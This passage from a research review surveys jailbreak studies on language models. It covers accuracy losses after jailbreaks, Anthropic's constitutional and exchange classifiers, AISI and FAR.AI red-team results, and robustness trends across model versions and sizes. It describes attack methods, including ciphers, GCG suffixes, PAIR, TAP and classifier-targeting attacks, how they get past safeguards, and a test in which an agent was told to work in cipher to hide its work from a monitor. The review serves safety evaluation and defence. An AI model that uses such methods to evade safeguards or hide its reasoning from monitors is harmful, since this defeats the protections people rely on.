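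Better judging only partly explains the lower numbers. An average quality score will usually be lower than a success rate, because a partly useful answer earns only part of a point. Some of the models tested were also newer than the attacks. GCG suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on the other two models, and Souly and colleagues suspected that developers had trained newer models to resist the suffixes. Some of the low scores therefore reflect refusals rather than empty answers.

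### Attacks on questions that models willingly answer

The team suspected that jailbreaks also made models less capable. To test this without refusals getting in the way, they sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and sent those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

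Some jailbreaks made models much less accurate. Bowen and colleagues report that GPT-4o normally answered 75% of MMLU questions correctly but scored below 15% with every version of Base64. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the replies probably contained no valid choice. In the first version of the StrongREJECT paper, Souly and colleagues counted only valid choices and still found that some jailbreaks reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 78% to 35%.

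The apparent trade-off between willingness and ability may be partly an artefact of how the researchers measured willingness. They searched for refusal phrases, the method that had done worst in their comparison of judges. If a model can't read a prompt and replies with gibberish, the reply contains no refusal phrase, so this method counts the model as willing. PAIR and the persuasion attack also fit the trade-off poorly, since they often got useful answers.

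### The jailbreak tax

StrongREJECT measures whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that even people struggle to judge whether bomb instructions would work. Researchers also usually can't see what the model would have written without its refusal training. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse biology and mathematics questions with known answers.

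They did this with three sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B), either by adding an instruction to refuse or, for the two smaller ones, by fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they triggered the model's existing refusals by rewording school mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. To check that the rewording had not spoiled a problem, they also wrote a version about odd but harmless subjects such as unicorns, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

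If *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers, the jailbreak tax is

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

Refusals don't count towards *J*, so the tax measures answer quality separately from how often the attack works. For example, the 70B model normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. With PAIR, the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken model's answers were right.

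Other attacks reduced accuracy much less. Many-shot prompts and fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy on the 70B model, although many-shot prompts got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. A simple instruction cancelling the order to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the added refusals had not damaged the model. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. Across attacks, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy.

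PAIR was one of the best attacks on StrongREJECT but had the highest tax here. One likely reason is that its attacking model rewrites the question. Changing one number ruins a mathematics problem, whereas a request for general instructions can be reworded heavily and keep its meaning. This may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers told TAP's attacking model to leave the core of the question alone, and TAP still cut accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems by more than 40%.

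They also found that the tax was about as high on the 405B model as on the smaller ones, and concluded that it is no lower for more capable models.

### Smaller losses on stronger models

In January 2026, jailbreaking still seemed to make a recent frontier model much less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, took the gap between the two as a warning that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

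In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published a much broader test of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most came from outside testers who had attacked Anthropic's working safeguards, and the rest came from academic papers. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science tests, including GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP (knowledge relevant to biological weapons) and CloningScenarios (multi-step laboratory problems).

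The researchers tried to get the best answers they could, as a determined attacker would. They combined each jailbreak with ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to decode the question before answering it, and kept the most accurate result. The scores without a jailbreak are also the best of ten. The table shows accuracy without and with a jailbreak, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column shows the share of accuracy lost, averaged over all five tests.

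| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | CloningScenarios | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 57.6% → 39.7% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 63.6% → 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 66.7% → 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 75.8% → 62.7% | 11% |
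| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 8% |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points when jailbroken, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.1. Most of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios, where it lost more points than Haiku because it started from a much higher score. On the other four tests, it lost about 3 points on average. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher on all five tests than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

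Zhu and colleagues think stronger models lose less accuracy mainly because they are better at decoding the ciphers that most of the jailbreaks used. In a review of answers from three of the models, success at decoding was strongly correlated with accuracy (0.79). Attacks without a cipher reduced Haiku's accuracy a good deal but the stronger models' accuracy very little. GCG suffixes hardly reduced any model's accuracy, presumably because they leave the question readable.

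Two other patterns fit the idea that a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs to answer the question. Jailbreaks that added more text generally reduced accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). Accuracy also fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only recall, with average losses of 22% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on WMDP. Zhu and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly, and they treat the second pattern as suggestive because it comes from five tests that also differ in other ways.

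The loss was also larger when the model had to do a long task. The researchers tested nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, running as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks, and its score fell by 40% on average. In the cipher attacks, they told the agent to keep working in cipher so that a monitor could not read its work, but it often reverted to plain text. They call the result preliminary, and a better-designed attack might reduce performance less.

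### Models, attacks and scoring

Zhu and colleagues used the same attacks and scoring for every model, so the decline in the jailbreak tax must come from the models and, in the last row of the table, from more reasoning. Base64 results from different studies give some support for this decline. Base64 made GPT-4o nearly useless in 2024, but by 2026 it barely reduced the performance of the more capable Claude models.

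Nikolić and colleagues may have missed this trend because their models were too weak to show it. Their largest Llama model scored 82.8% on WMDP biology without a jailbreak, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not use identical questions or prompts, but the strongest models in the earlier study seem to be about as capable as the weakest in the later one.

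The later study also tested different attacks. All 28 of its jailbreaks were fixed templates, some with a cipher, so it didn't include PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite the question and had some of the highest taxes in 2025. Although a stronger target model can decode a difficult cipher, it can't recover a number that the attacking model left out of the question. Nobody has shown that the tax has also fallen for rewriting attacks, though a better attacking model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

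Scoring explains some of the difference between the studies. Keeping the best of ten prompt versions raised the jailbroken scores by several percentage points over using any one version throughout. This may have helped the strongest models most, because they could follow the instruction to decode first, while Haiku 4.5 often did best with a plain question. The multiple-choice format can also raise scores, because a model that can't decode the question can still guess, and some of the ten versions showed the answer options in plain text.

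Another reason for caution is that the study covers only Claude models and assumes that results on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also can't get past Anthropic's current filters, so their average accuracy loss may differ from that of an attack that works. The most worrying exception is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that puts optimised text in front of the question to get past a filter. Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack, and versions that were better at getting past the filter did not reduce accuracy more.

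The average loss of ability across jailbreak methods was never very reassuring, because an attacker can choose the method that reduces ability least. In 2025, fine-tuning and many-shot prompts already reduced ability only slightly. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a loss of ability in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

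The criticism of lenient judges still holds, because it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The expectation that a successful jailbreak will spoil the answer has held up less well. It is still fairly accurate for complicated ciphers on weaker models, and perhaps for long tasks, but testing only Haiku 4.5 would have overestimated the average loss on the strongest model by a factor of four.

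## Frontier systems with classifiers around the model

Most of the attacks described so far only had to overcome a model's own refusals. Since 2025, some developers have also run classifiers around their strongest models, mainly for requests about weapons and hacking. A prompt that would get past the model's refusals may still fail, because a separate classifier can block the question or cut off the answer.

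Suppose an input classifier gives a request *q* the harmfulness score *a*(*q*), and an output classifier gives the model's answer *m*(*q*) the score *b*(*m*(*q*)). The user sees the whole answer only if

*a*(*q*) < *s* and *b*(*m*(*q*)) < *t*

where the developer chooses the thresholds *s* and *t*. A jailbreak now has to look harmless to the first classifier, make the model comply, and produce an answer that looks harmless to the second classifier. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also block more innocent requests. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the system refuses harmless requests.

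### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

The best-documented system of this kind comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which subjects to allow and which to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote example questions and answers on both allowed and blocked subjects. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreaks to them, and used them to fine-tune language models. To cover a new danger, they could change the rules and generate new examples.

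The input classifier reads the prompt and is also trained to block attempts to set up a secret code. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and can stop the answer partway through. The output classifier helps against GCG suffixes and many-shot prompts because both attacks change the prompt but still produce readable harmful text.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively participated. They were offered up to $15,000 to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with a single technique. They spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on this, based on usage logs. No technique in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. When the researchers required the same level of detail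 as the unrestricted model, the most successful participant got six answers across all their reports.

The prototype would have been nearly unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The scoring also had weaknesses, and in the best reports participants had often reworded a question until it was almost innocent, or gotten very long answers that happened to include many of the details the automated judge checked for. Nobody succeeded with many-shot prompts or the well-known universal prompts that worked on unprotected models.

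Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts on systems with different protections. The success rate was about 16% on a model without refusal training and 14% on the normal model. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The 16% rate is probably so low because participants had already changed their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training still reduced the success of these prompts far less than the classifiers did.

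The researchers then built a more practical version from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, covering only chemical weapons. In automated tests with kinds of jailbreak left out of its training, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to under 5% with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7%. But the human testers never attacked this version. The paper's abstract reports their 3,000 hours of testing alongside the small rise in refusals, although the testing was done on the earlier version.

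### A cheaper second generation

In further testing, attackers found universal jailbreaks for the original classifier design. One weakness was that the output classifier judged each answer without seeing the question, and some answers look harmless out of context. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

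The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the original pair, so the researchers put a classifier that needed less in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed. The probe needs almost no extra computation, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

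The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The compute figures are for the classifiers alone, relative to the original design.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Prompts sent by testers | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
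| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is that the new design uses less compute. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because the testers found so few jailbreaks. At the original design's rate, 198,000 prompts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so finding only one is encouraging but could be partly luck. The drop in refusals is also smaller than it first seems, because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, while their own version of the original design refused only 0.073%.

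Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. They had also found none for the two-stage version without the probe, but experts outside the paid testing programme found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore only limited evidence that specialists would fail too.

The second-generation classifiers were based on Anthropic's small Haiku models, yet they protected the larger Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fairly well. This complicates the argument by Wei and colleagues that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Recognising a few dangerous subjects is presumably easier than giving expert answers about them. But a classifier's ability still matters, since Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were more robust than smaller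 ones trained on the same data. Attackers can also target the classifiers themselves, as in Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI introduced in February 2026.

Adding classifiers can change which attack is strongest. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasion prompts of Zeng and colleagues with a new attack designed to get past classifiers as well as the model. The persuasion prompts worked better on an unprotected 14B Qwen model. With classifiers added, the persuasion prompts succeeded 0% of the time and the new attack 71%. Someone who tested the protected system only with the attack that worked best on the bare model would have concluded that the system was secure.

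### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed only ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system, because a publicly known attack worked on it. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new attack.

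By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The two times behind the often-cited 40-fold improvement measure somewhat different work. The ten minutes covered finding and applying an existing attack, whereas the seven hours included inventing one. However, the figure may understate the progress, because the newer system faced better attackers. Davies, who presented these results at a FAR.AI event, said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend.

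The results also depended heavily on the subject of the request. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours.

Davies thinks this variation explains why outsiders get different impressions of how hard jailbreaking is. A company may correctly report that a new model is well protected against biological misuse, while users quickly post other harmful answers from the same model. An attack from 2023 could fail on a question about pathogens but succeed on a request for a scam email, so a study that tested only one of these requests would mislead readers about whether the attack still works.

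### Investment or capability

Davies and AISI now credit the improvement mainly to the effort that companies put into safeguards. Davies recalls that when he started in the field, some people expected smarter models to recognise attacks without any special protection.

The weak relationship between capability and robustness mentioned earlier comes from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan. More capable models did slightly better, but the difference was much smaller than the 40-fold change between AISI's two systems. Capability therefore explains little of that change, and the competition data don't show what explains the rest.

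The contrast between five hours and ten minutes is more informative because both times come from the same model, with the same capability in both tests. Classifiers that cover biology but not other subjects would produce this pattern. However, AISI points out that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, which could explain some of the gap.

The most direct evidence is Anthropic's own experiment, in which adding classifiers to an unchanged model cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. Together, these results are good evidence that targeted work on safeguards drove most of the improvement, but they don't show that capability is irrelevant. AISI notes that a more capable system may be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that its monitoring classifier cannot.

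### Newer results from AISI

AISI's tests of OpenAI's 2026 models focused on hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a universal jailbreak that AISI developed in six hours. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

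AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation for the model, the jailbreaks seemed to leave its hacking ability intact. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

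OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, for its own automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even if such investment makes systems harder to jailbreak, it had not made this one secure against specialists, at least for hacking requests.

AISI's series of times is hard to extend much beyond this. Most of its red-team posts from July to November 2026 are about other subjects, such as cheating in evaluations and monitoring AI agents. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes what the model did by itself with its hacking classifiers switched off, so it does not test jailbreaks. Access may also be getting more difficult. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly would not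 let AISI test their new models, and that Anthropic had declined twice within a month.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's results from July 2026 look better for the strongest systems, since Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Their cost estimates assume that an attacker tries random combinations of known techniques. The average cost was $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 on Grok for hacking alone. The estimates also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than as actual prices.

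The $14,000 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, is a statistical lower limit, calculated from a search that found nothing. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such combinations do, since 0.997^1000 is about 5%. A working combination may still exist, and a skilled attacker would not search at random. But one expert's 500 hand-picked combinations also failed on both systems, which makes the result more convincing.

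Timm and colleagues filtered the combinations in three rounds. In each of the five subject areas, a combination had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests, then at least half of 24, and finally at least 75% of 72. Half of the requests were technical and mentioned no bad intention, and the other half were more openly malicious. An automated judge counted an answer as a success only if it was relevant, complied with the request and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list.

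This strict judging probably made every system look somewhat safer than it was. In a sample of 600 answers labelled by people, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share of jailbreaks across the whole evaluation, a measured success rate of 75% would mean that a jailbreak had worked on about 98% of requests.

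The problem was worst in biology, where the judge missed about a third of the real jailbreaks. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect jailbreak would have scored only about 67%. They can't have been spread that evenly, because the researchers found universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the fact that they found none on Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that biology is well protected there. The same judge scored all the systems, so its errors are unlikely to explain the large gap between the best and worst systems.

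*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with existing defences. The researchers built their attacks mainly from published techniques, so they were unlikely to find an unknown class. The point about existing defences is more informative. The same attacks failed on two competing products, so Google and xAI could apparently have stopped them with methods already in use elsewhere.

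Timm and colleagues attribute the strong results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a layered system with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. This explanation is plausible and agrees with AISI's view. But the researchers tested finished systems from outside, so they can't tell how much of the effect came from the classifiers and how much from better refusal training.

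Two differences between the tests could explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol while AISI succeeded in every round. AISI attacked pre-launch versions, and OpenAI had worked on the reported weaknesses by the time FAR.AI tested the public model. AISI's specialists could also develop new attacks, whereas FAR.AI used only fixed prompts.

Other research suggests that attacks on well-defended systems succeed mainly by adapting to the model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that those models almost completely resisted fixed ways of disguising a request, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that kept adjusting to the model.

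### The Fable 5 restriction

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw one of the leading models worldwide. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. The company also offered Claude Mythos, a version without the same safeguards, to trusted organisations. On June 12, the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using either model, citing national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not distinguish citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

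The government reportedly imposed the restrictions because Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to search for security vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Anthropic called the jailbreak "narrow" and argued that it gave no more help with malicious activity than other publicly available models do. Anthropic then worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

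FAR.AI tested the strengthened version of Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its result doesn't show how the version released on June 9 would have done.

The dispute was more about how serious the jailbreak was than whether it worked, and there was no agreed way to judge its severity. A bypass that exposes one kind of task is less serious than a universal jailbreak for a whole subject, but most studies count both as successes. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it called for a "shared industry framework" for judging the severity of jailbreaks.

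The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, has proposed a framework for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reported in November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that it grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use. The framework is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first.

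Anthropic's two arguments in June correspond to the first two criteria. It called the jailbreak narrow, which is a claim about scope, and compared Fable 5 with other public models, which is a claim about added capability. An attack success rate measures scope at best. It doesn't measure whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, or how much skill or money the attack takes.

A shared scale alone would not have settled the June dispute. To grade the added capability, Anthropic and the government would first have had to agree on which other models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that list changes with every new release.

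## What decided which findings lasted

Most jailbreak prompts published since 2023 have stopped working on closed models, but most methods still work on some models. The table gives the outcome for each case.

| Case | Published prompts | Method | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play and rewording | Mostly patched on closed models | Kept working, except on the best-defended systems | Held up |
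| Encoded requests | Base64 patched | Kept working with new ciphers, mainly on models without reasoning | Held up, apart from the claim that random ciphers can't work |
| Many-shot prompts | No fixed text | Worked on leading models in 2024, with little evidence since | Held up on a later small model |
| PAIR, TAP and Crescendo | PAIR and TAP prompts transferred poorly even when new | Kept working with newer attackers | Held up for the attacker's ability, doubtful for small first steps |
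| GCG suffixes | Rarely retested | Kept working with the weights; transfer to closed models mostly stopped | Held up for why suffixes work, disputed for why they transfer |
| Prefilled replies | No fixed text | Patched on new Claude models, kept working on downloaded models | Held up |
| Fine-tuning and editing activations | No prompt needed | Kept working on downloaded models | Held up, with refinements |
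| Optimised images | Rarely worked on other models | Kept working with the weights; never worked well on leading closed models | Held up where researchers could test it |
| Loss of ability after a jailbreak | – | – | Much weaker on stronger models |

The explanations held up best, but some are so broad that they would be hard to refute. More specific claims, such as those about random ciphers and lost ability, held up less well.

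### Thirty attacks under one judge

The studies behind these outcomes used different requests, judges and numbers of tries. Fang and colleagues removed many of these differences by running their 30 rebuilt attacks on the same ten models. AI agents read each paper and wrote the code, which took 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could also consult the original code for 22 of the attacks.

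The researchers first ran each attack on a model from its own paper, with the original settings where possible. The rebuilt attacks scored higher than the published figures in 16 cases and lower in 14, and the average difference in either direction was 5.7 percentage points. The largest gain was from 68% to 88%, partly because the new version retried more reliably. The largest drop was from 72% to 56%.

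If a rebuilt attack fails on its original target, it did not reproduce, and either the new code or the old paper may be wrong. If it works there but fails on another model, it does not transfer. The rebuilt TAP succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o, close to the published 94%, but never on GPT-5.1. A coding error is therefore unlikely to explain its failure on GPT-5.1.

For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues used AdvBench requests and a GPT-4o judge throughout. The table shows five of the ten models.

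| Target model | Average success rate | Lowest and highest for any attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% and 100% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% and 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% and 82% |

The two models that resisted attacks best on average still had serious weaknesses. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but the puzzle attack Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time, and an attack that asks for an analysis of a crime report succeeded 51%. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, but one that gives the model two tasks at once succeeded 94% of the time. Anyone who tested GPT-5.1 with only one of these attacks could have concluded that it was secure or almost defenceless, depending on the attack.

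Results on GPT-4 were also a poor guide to which kind of attack would work best on GPT-5.1. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variations. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with the revising attacks averaging 26.8% and the random ones 50.9%. But only five attacks were of the random kind, and two of those were versions of the same two-task attack. Without those two, the random attacks averaged about 24% on GPT-5.1.

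Requests written as code, database queries or equations succeeded 65.2% of the time on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, although OpenAI made both models. Fang and colleagues suggest that a commercial assistant has to handle such formats reliably, which gives attackers more formats to exploit.

The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 probably overstates how much OpenAI's defences improved. Nearly all the original results were on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and researchers would be less likely to publish an attack that had failed on those models. GPT-5.1 came out after most of the attacks, so most of them weren't selected for working on it. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because the attacks still averaged 71.4% on Qwen3-14B, and none of the 30 original results was on that model. Qwen3-14B is also about a year newer than GPT-4o, so a later release date doesn't guarantee better resistance.

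The comparison has other limits. AdvBench is repetitive and bluntly worded, and a single judge's errors could affect every result. The attacks kept their original budgets, so some sent far more text than others. The study left out images and attacks that need access to a model's weights. The newest model it tested dates from November 2025, so the results can't show how well the attacks would work on the frontier systems of late 2026.

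### Successive versions of the same model

Successive models in the same family can become less resistant to jailbreaks as well as more resistant. Liu, Cong and colleagues ran PAIR, TAP and GPTfuzz on successive GPT, Llama and Qwen models in *Robustness Over Time* (2026). GPTfuzz makes random changes to human-written jailbreaks and keeps the ones that work. All three methods search for new prompts, so the study tested whether the methods still worked on later models, not whether old prompts did.

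The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks best, better than the January 2024 snapshot that replaced it. Shen and colleagues had also found that most DAN-style prompts stopped working on the November snapshot. But it was much worse at ordinary tasks. On one test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, it scored 19%, while the snapshots before and after it scored 87% and 74%.

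Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems at OpenAI damaged the model's other abilities. The November snapshot also often failed to follow formatting instructions. Poor instruction-following alone may make a model harder to jailbreak, so some of the snapshot's resistance may not have come from better safety training.

The other families had no steady trend either. GPT-4's January 2024 snapshot resisted all three attacks best, but its April snapshot was the weakest against GPTfuzz. The newest GPT-4o snapshot was the most resistant GPT-4o version. The newest 32B Qwen model refused plain requests more often than its predecessors, but the attacks worked better on it. Its developers had apparently improved its handling of plain requests more than its resistance to disguised ones.

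In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) sent the same 726 prompts to four models and later to their successors, and people rated the answers. Twenty-six professional testers wrote the prompts, half of them text only and half with an image. Role play was the most common technique.

| Older and newer model | Text only | With an image | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 19% → 27% |
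| Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 9% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 62% → 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 39% → 34% |

The increases for GPT and Claude seem to contradict the results of Fang and colleagues, but the two studies scored answers differently. Ford and colleagues counted any harmful content as a success, apparently even if raters judged the harm minor. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often. A rater may find slight harm in one of GPT-5's safe partial answers but none in a refusal.

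Stricter rating could explain some of the increase, since 17 people rated the older models and 12 rated the newer ones. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell. The study is good evidence that updates can change which prompts succeed, particularly prompts with images, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 gives attackers more useful help than GPT-4o did.

### Model size

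If larger models were always safer, researchers could treat jailbreak success rates on small models as an upper limit for larger ones. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) combined harmful requests with published jailbreak texts and found that the success rate fell steeply with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was 71% at 0.5B parameters, 51% at 7B and 13% at 72B. In the Llama family, it fell from 66% at 1B to 17% at 70B.

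The gap between small and large models was already there before the jailbreak. To compare models that start from different levels, Pal used the change in log-odds:

shift = log(*p*₂ / (1 − *p*₂)) − log(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁))

Here *p*₁ is the success rate of the plain requests and *p*₂ the rate with a jailbreak text. The success rate rose from 11.8% to 70.8% on the smallest Qwen model and from 1.8% to 12.6% on the largest. The increases are 59 and 11 percentage points, but the shifts in log-odds are 2.9 and 2.1. Across all 12 models, the shift was between 1.7 and 2.9, so the jailbreak texts multiplied the odds of success by between about 6 and 18. The small models did worse mostly because their refusals were weaker even without a jailbreak text.

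The models differed in more than size. Pal ran the small ones locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through online services with different settings. The exceptions also suggest that training matters. Attacks succeeded 25% of the time on Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8B parameters, and 41% of the time on the 47B Mixtral.

Tests with other attacks gave different results. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* found no relation between model size and the success of conversational attacks. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no correlation between size and average attack success among small models (0.11), but correlations of 0.44 and 0.50 for two attacks that use readable text. Larger models understand such prompts better, which may be why these attacks worked more often on them. Liu and colleagues also found that larger Llama models tended to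 be less resistant to PAIR, TAP and GPTfuzz than smaller ones.

Sometimes mid-sized models are the most vulnerable. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attack success rates peak at 14B parameters for Qwen2.5, 9B for Qwen3.5 and 12B for Gemma, and are lower for both smaller and larger models. Success with ciphers rose and fell in a similar way.

*Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found the rising part of this pattern inside a single model, a version of Llama 3 that can stop after some of its layers. As the model used more layers, it became more capable, GCG found suffixes more easily, and the attacks succeeded more often. The link between capability and vulnerability was much weaker in a similar version of Llama 2.

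*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of size from that of safety training. It mainly tested models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, because it is easy to check whether an attack has made them misclassify something. Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better only on some tasks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, which had about 12B parameters. On spam, however, a 6.7B model was easier to fool than one less than a fiftieth of its size.

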